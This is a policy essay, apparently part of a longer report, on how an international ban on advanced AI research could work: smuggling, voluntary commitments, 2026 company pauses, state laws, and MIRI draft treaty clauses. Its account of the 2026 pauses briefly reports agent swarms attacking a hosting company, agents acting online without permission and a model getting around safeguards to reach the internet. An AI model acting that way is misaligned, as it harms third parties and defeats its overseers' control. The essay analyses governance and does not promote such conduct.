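Chinese companies also moved some of their work abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because a data centre there could legally rent them the Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. A research team would need to carry even less, but it could move only if some country with enough chips stayed outside the treaty or failed to enforce it.

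Others smuggled chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. By December 2026 he had admitted to the Senate that smugglers had handled certain Nvidia chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). A manufacturer can profit from smuggling without taking part, because the intermediary pays for the chips like any other customer. The manufacturer therefore has little reason to ask where they go.

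### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best existing ones, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched them.

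The study scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of 16 companies scored zero. A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, which is reasonable for security measures. Outsiders could not tell which, and they would have the same trouble checking a company's claim that it had stopped banned research.

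In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, twice graded companies' plans for keeping control of superintelligence and gave none of them more than a D.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a promise. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic no longer promised to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The pledge had lasted for as long as keeping it put Anthropic at little disadvantage, but Kaplan's explanation is also consistent with a willingness to accept a limit that applied to rivals too.

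### The pauses of 2026

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also halted some training, after agents in test environments acted on the internet without permission. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers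 to security work.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after another model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when training restarted.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, which did not follow an incident. It said it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News (2026) added in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

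But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the lost time. A research ban is meant to stop this kind of work. The pauses show that companies will sometimes suspend large training runs for a few weeks, but they offer hardly any evidence that companies would give up research.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the new model made research 30 percent faster, the wait would set Anthropic back by about four days of research at the old speed, which it could make up in a little over three days with the new model. The wait would therefore slow development very little, but regulators could lengthen it once companies were used to it.

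### The September proposal and the White House accord

On 12 September, Amodei had called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over much of the internet. He thought another year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and a limit on the pace, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the proposal for outside evaluators.

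*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance of the technology. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) also points to forces still pushing for speed.

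The evaluators have had less access than Amodei proposed. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies gave them some access, but not the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Fear of losing intellectual property also helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says it is one page long. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator,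 and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The controls are supposed to cover dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to stop models from breaking into other systems.

The accord's signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord does not limit research or the size of a training run, and nobody can enforce it in court.

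CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met American officials on 3 December and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so they will do much of the work on the standards themselves. A government task force is due to report around the beginning of February on the risks and opportunities of AI.

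### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Few companies want to give up a market of about 450 million people, and most of the leading ones have complied, at least on paper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements for these models. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

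Companies lobbied to change and delay the EU's AI Act. Yew and Judge describe how Google, commenting on a draft, argued for prioritizing privacy-protecting technology and pointed out that such technology would make it harder to give regulators access to datasets. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the law. A year later, the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, which apply to uses such as hiring and medical devices, by 12 to 16 months.

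In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and could have made them liable for failures. Anthropic first asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious support. According to Yew and Judge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the young science of testing AI was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The governor vetoed the bill but in 2025 signed a lighter one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

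Such a law leaves much to the company that writes the framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to this model. According to thezvi, Anthropic has one framework for the California law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as a sign that a company will write one document for regulators and another that it means to use.

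New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

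OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over a bill in Illinois. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported the bill, which would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of sales. A fine that small cannot deter a company from profitable research, though a conviction might still frighten its customers and investors. A ban that relied on penalties would need fines closer to the European maximum, or prison sentences for executives.

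### Do companies want rules that bind their rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would slow down more if others had to. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says only a law can make everyone comply.

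Companies also have a legal reason to ask the government for help. Competitors that agree among themselves to develop products more slowly might break competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. A company may therefore sincerely want a common limit but be unable to arrange one.

A less generous explanation is that companies support rules that cost them little. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on audits and evaluators, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue, and a start-up with $200 million would spend half. A general slowdown would also protect the leading companies. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the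 largest such sale in history, according to UA.News, and it announced the delay eleven days later.

Companies' past promises give reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, and that an international authority should inspect the most powerful projects. A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required much less. It said such rules should come from the federal government, but the bill would also have covered its main competitors, since they all do business in California.

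Some recent proposals would be expensive for the companies that make them. Under Amodei's plan for federal legislation, a regulator could block the release of a dangerous model. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have followed the rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted to keep its costs down would ask for the opposite on both points, as others in the industry have done.

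OpenAI has offered to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this could help its competitors. The company suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But reinforcement learning can improve a model's skills without improving its predictions, so a company might stay just short of the perplexity threshold and still build a more capable model, much as Nvidia kept its chips within the export rules.

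The two leading companies probably want a rule that slows everyone but keeps the two of them in business and near the front. DuPont wanted much the same in 1986 and helped make the Montreal Protocol possible. But this is not evidence that the two companies would support a ban on research. Both still intend to build more capable systems, and neither has proposed stopping. thezvi points out that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause even if every relevant country took part.

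### Investors, insurers, customers and staff

Scher expects a research ban to reduce investment in the restricted work as the legal and financial risks grow, which is part of the reason he informally estimates that research effort would fall by at least 90 percent. A company with public shareholders, such as Anthropic, would face more pressure because American law requires it to tell them about important risks and lets them sue if it misleads them. To hide a large banned project, its executives would have to deceive its auditors and investors as well as the police.

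Insurers would probably refuse to cover losses from banned research, because they generally do not cover deliberate crimes. A director who approved such research would therefore risk their own money. Several American insurers were already wary of lawful AI in late 2025, when they asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The lack of coverage would hardly affect a small secret team, which would have no reason to buy insurance.

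Customers can press companies to adopt practices that customers can see. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that competitors become interested in one of Anthropic's safety practices after a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He says customers sometimes have the same effect, but gives no figures for either claim. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they think it will help them get hired. Customers can judge the quality of an AI service they buy, but they cannot see which research methods went into it.

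Staff can do more, because they know what the company is working on. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and Alberto thinks this helped bring safety into the mainstream. But employees also own shares. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, while a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was in preparation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Some of them surely acted out of loyalty, but a ban would put many employees' savings at risk, and they might prefer to keep quiet about a violation.

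The main difference from the CFC case is the money at stake. DuPont gave up 2 percent of its sales, whereas AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A research ban would not end all of that business, because companies could still sell access to existing models under the kind of agreement Scher discusses. They would also save what they now spend on developing new ones.

A hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue might spend $20 billion on running its models and $35 billion on research and training, losing $5 billion a year. If a ban ended that research and training spending and prices held, the company would earn $30 billion a year. Prices might fall, because competitors could catch up and nobody could pull ahead again, but the company would have a reasonable chance of surviving.

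Its shareholders would still lose money under the ban. Suppose they had valued the company at $1 trillion because they expected rapid growth. Without that growth, they might value it at 20 times its yearly profit, or $600 billion. Reversing the ban would then be worth $400 billion to them. A campaign that raised the chance of reversal by one percentage point would be worth $4 billion, about 40 times the $100 million that Leading the Future started with. A large, well-known company would therefore probably obey the ban and spend heavily to reverse it.

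## Treaty clauses for research that cannot be inspected

A company that obeys a ban while lobbying against it will also pay lawyers to look for gaps in the text. A ban without inspectors has to define the forbidden work clearly enough for an honest researcher to recognise it, and it needs clauses that make secret research riskier for the people who do it. Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft are meant to do both.

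### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods of training on scattered machines, if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
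- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains free as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

A Research Controls division, in which every party has a representative, classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the division. The draft does not specify which research belongs in each class, so states would sign before they knew exactly what they had banned. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling on a particular project.

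The article also forbids governments to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its own part of the work. The article makes no exception for a lecturer who explains a banned method to show why it is dangerous. A narrower clause could forbid teaching only when it trains people to do the banned work.

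Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers from any member country and supply full-time auditors for selected organisations, such as former AI companies. Scher compares these auditors to the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft therefore provides for inspection where the organisation is known.

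### The broader earlier version

An earlier *Article VIII*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use. It set no minimum size for the improvement, so it would have covered an engineer making a chatbot's answers slightly cheaper. It also restricted all methods of training on consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, including unpromising ones, with no exemption for applied research. The site's full draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did let the treaty's council vote by a two-thirds majority to permit particular training runs, such as those for medical technology.

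The earlier version excluded methods that leave the trained model unchanged, such as better prompts. That boundary is clear, but it leaves out ways to get better results from a finished model. The notes to the later draft say that a ban must cover improvements in how models run, but the draft lists only training methods.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also proposed broader monitoring. Its Article IX provided for tracking researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs, but the later draft dropped the word "whereabouts".

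The narrower version spares more harmless work, but somebody has to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean. A method that cuts compute by 20 percent does not sound dramatic, but five such methods together cut it to about a third of the original amount, which is a year of progress at the historical rate. The division would have to count small gains together, or a company could make dramatic progress through steps that are each too small to qualify.

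### Activity, purpose or outcome

A treaty can define banned research by activity (what people do), by purpose (why they do it) or by outcome (what it leads to). The Biological Weapons Convention uses purpose, but purpose is a weak test for AI because nearly every AI project has a peaceful justification.

Two national bills define the AI they cover largely by outcome. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban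 on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not support the bill.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, argues that a law banning only AI that causes human extinction can't be applied until the extinction has happened. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks.) Other laws apply before harm occurs. European authorities can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in, and nuclear inspectors work with set quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

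In the discussion of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, readers objected that most proposals already use limits on compute or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the claim was too broad and applied mainly to campaigners' language. The criticism also applies only partly to the two bills, since they ban capabilities that testers might find before a system does any harm. But testers need a finished system, and a research ban is meant to stop people before they have one. Applying an outcome test to research therefore means forecasting what a finding will make possible.

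The British bill, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, also lists activities, which it calls "ASI precursor accelerants". They include running AI research from start to finish. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote the bill with a parliamentary lawyer and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. The bill treats an AI system as acting with "material autonomy" if the system influences the goals or methods of the research and no human has approved them before each main stage. A company might avoid the definition by having an engineer approve every stage without reading the plans. Ministers could respond by adding activities to the list.

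Three invented projects show how the definitions differ. The last row treats the MIRI draft of November 2025 as a forecast test, though the draft also names activities.

| Definition | Cheaper training for medical imaging | Safety study that also speeds up training | Training on scattered home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (earlier draft) | Restricted if it improves a method that frontier developers use | Restricted | Restricted |
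| Purpose | Free | Free | Free if the purpose is peaceful |
| Outcome, after the fact | Free | Free until someone builds a banned system | Free until someone builds a banned system |
| Forecast (MIRI, November 2025) | Free unless it also advances general AI | Restricted if the gain is large | Restricted if it could produce superintelligence outside monitored sites |

Whether the treaty covers the **medical project** depends on whether its method works for other kinds of networks. If the method relies on human lungs looking much alike, language-model developers gain nothing from it. If it is a better way to adjust any network during training, they could use it at once. The radiologists who invented it may not know which is true, so they need somewhere to ask before they publish.

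In the **safety study**, researchers investigate why a model deceives its users and find that half of its training data is useless. Their work was legal until they made the discovery. The reporting system in Article IX is meant for such cases, but the draft does not guarantee immunity to people who report an accidental discovery. A treaty could do so for anyone who reports within, say, 30 days. Under the draft, reports also go to the Research Controls division, where every government has a representative, so a full report could spread the method that the treaty bans. A safer rule would pass on only the type of discovery and its approximate size. Scher also suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. This would prevent some accidents and make it harder to pass off a deliberate violation as an accident, but nobody can reliably predict what a study will find.

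A purpose test works worst for **home-computer training**. Hospitals might use this method to train a model together without sharing patients' records, but someone else could use it to train a dangerous model without a large site for inspectors to find. A definition by activity works best because the danger lies in the method itself.

Exact definitions can also fail to cover what they were meant to cover. One reader of the lawyer's essay pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features but left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Another, who works in Tokyo, described how Japan's tax authority keeps its rules vague, publishes answers to companies' questions and does not treat those answers as binding if a company exploits them in bad faith. That approach might suit licences and research grants, but it would work badly for prison sentences, because people have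 to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. A research ban could therefore have a short, exact list of crimes and require licences for a broader class of work.

### Whistleblowers and sworn statements

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that satellites miss, though a small team may have nobody willing to talk. Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, suppliers, officials and their families against dismissal, prosecution and violence. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and makes mistreating a whistleblower a breach of the treaty. Governments must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. There are American precedents for this. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, plus their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

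The draft does not require cash rewards for informants. Scher and colleagues say governments could offer them, but a state might object that its rivals were paying its citizens to betray it. The American scheme that Scher uses as a model pays informants out of penalties, but a government caught doing secret research might not pay any penalties, so the treaty would need a separate fund for rewards.

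Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to lie. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted he had invented it. A treaty could withhold rewards until independent evidence had confirmed a report. But asylum has to come sooner, because an honest informant may be in danger before anyone can check the story.

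Scher suggests a cheaper measure, in which high-risk organisations regularly submit sworn statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no restricted research is under way or planned. Since 2002, American law has made company chiefs certify financial reports in a similar way, with criminal penalties for lying. Individual employees would be responsible for these statements, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for a company's promise. It may also be easier to prove in court that a statement was false than that a method was "dramatically" more efficient.

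The result depends on who chooses the signatories. A company would choose people who know nothing. Suppose instead that the national agency picks them at random from 1,000 staff:

| Staff who know of the banned work | Chance that 5 signatories include one of them | Chance that 50 signatories include one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 41% | Over 99% |

An employee who knows about the work must then report it, refuse to sign, or lie under oath. This would not hinder a secret state project, because the government could order its staff to sign.

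### Paid work for displaced researchers

A ban would put thousands of specialists out of work and make them easier for a secret project to recruit. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in contact with colleagues abroad. Scher and colleagues give no figures on how many scientists the center kept away from weapons work, so the example shows that governments will pay for such a scheme, but not how well it works.

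Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $400,000 a year would cost $2 billion a year. Some of the best earn far more, and a secret employer could outbid the fund for the few it wanted. Recipients could also do banned work in their spare time. But the agency could use the payments to see who was still in a declared job, without having to follow people around.

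It is less clear what the researchers should do. Alignment research would suit their skills, but it often needs the same experiments as the banned work. Medical and scientific applications carry less risk of an accidental discovery that speeds up AI in general.

### Pairing the ban with compute limits

A compute limit makes a secret discovery harder to use in a large training run because inspectors review the code. In the earlier version, an application to train a model was approved automatically if the treaty agency did not reply within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline, but reviewing unfamiliar code takes time, so a better rule would require an explicit answer.

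Restricting three of the four kinds of research also protects the compute limit, and two of these restrictions are fairly easy to check. Chip designers depend on software from a few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and on a small number of advanced factories. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to see whether they had improved. The usual objection to unverifiable promises therefore hardly applies to the chip clauses.

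Negotiators could put these clauses and the compute limit in one treaty, and the ban on training methods in another. A dispute over an unprovable charge of secret research would then be less likely to destroy the part that inspectors can check. The earlier version expected governments to spread its contents over several treaties anyway. Having two treaties would still not help inspectors find a hidden site, and a government that lost faith in one might leave both.

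### Consultation on suspicion

A false rumour can cause an unverified ban to collapse, so governments need a quick way to question each other. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the draft treaty's Executive Council can investigate and may order a challenge inspection. The accused government must then open the site within 24 hours.

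In the earlier version, a majority of a 15-member council could order such an inspection. The later draft requires consensus, and the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. This makes the treaty easier for them to sign, but they are also the two most important countries to inspect. Twenty-four hours is also enough time to delete a program.

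Consultation works best for resolving misunderstandings. A government can explain why a group of scientists has stopped publishing, or voluntarily offer a visit. But it cannot prove that no secret team exists, and the accuser may be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

### Review, stages and withdrawal

AI changes so fast that any list of banned methods will soon be out of date. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years, compared with every five under the Biological Weapons Convention. Between conferences, the technical body can change the definitions unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. In the earlier version, the agency's head could also change the limits of restricted research immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power would close a dangerous gap quickly, but it could also immediately criminalize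 experiments that had been lawful. Emergency changes should at least apply only to future work and give researchers time to stop safely.

Under the later draft, the council can amend the treaty by itself. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, other countries might have to pass criminal laws against research that neither their governments nor their parliaments had agreed to ban. Those countries could give their views at review conferences but not vote.

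The treaty's parties can also use scheduled reviews to decide when the ban should end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods work. Scientists accepted earlier pauses partly because they expected to resume their work. But the proposed conditions are vague, and a government that had fallen behind might never agree that they had been met.

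Entering a treaty in **stages** lets governments begin before they trust each other. In one scenario from Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese leaders start with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Tighter limits follow. Each stage gives each side some evidence of whether the other keeps its word. But research continues in the meantime, and a state that sees a ban coming can hide chips and recruit staff. The earlier version recommended against starting with smaller steps because, it said, the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late.

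**Withdrawal** terms should make leaving openly more attractive than cheating, and the MIRI draft may do the opposite. Under the draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, give up or disable all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be sabotaged or attacked if it then works towards superintelligence. Suppose these terms would do a state 10 units of harm, while being caught cheating would do it 20. If it sees a 30 percent chance of being caught, the expected harm from cheating is only 6, so it would stay in the treaty and break it in secret.

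Easier withdrawal terms would encourage openness but leave a departing state with everything it needs to race ahead. One compromise is a long notice period during which the chips stay in place under inspection. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would stop a departing state from using known clusters, but under any clause its scientists would keep the knowledge they had gained.

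### Surveillance and abuse of power

Many of these clauses give governments more power over scientists. An official could accuse a political opponent of banned research, use an interview to collect trade secrets, or withhold permission from a university that had criticised the government. Scher himself warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Some measures on his list go much further than the MIRI draft. They include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project.

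Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they expect between one and ten people to control it, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and conduct extensive surveillance. This is a serious argument for a ban, but it persuades only people who think that such a system is likely and that a ban would prevent it. It also does not justify every measure used to enforce a ban.

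Some of the danger depends on how many people the agency watches. Suppose 20 people do banned research and a screening test catches half of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Applied to the 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies, the test flags about 10 violators and 50 innocent people. Applied to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, it flags the same 10 violators, if they are all in the group, but 700 innocent people. An agency should therefore keep its list short and treat a flag only as a reason to ask questions.

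Courts can limit abuse too. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve searches. The treaty could also require the agency to delete interview records after a fixed period and publish how many people it had questioned. Secrecy rules might weaken these safeguards. Scher and colleagues cite, as a model for protecting information, an intelligence practice that forbids recipients to share a secret without the source's permission, in some cases even with an oversight body. Judges and parliamentary committees would need an exception to such a rule.

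The whistleblower clause has a similar gap. It protects people who report treaty violations or activities that could cause extinction, but it does not clearly protect an official who reports that the agency is spying on journalists. Adding that protection would have little downside. It would help most in countries with independent courts and a free press, and much less where the government controls both.
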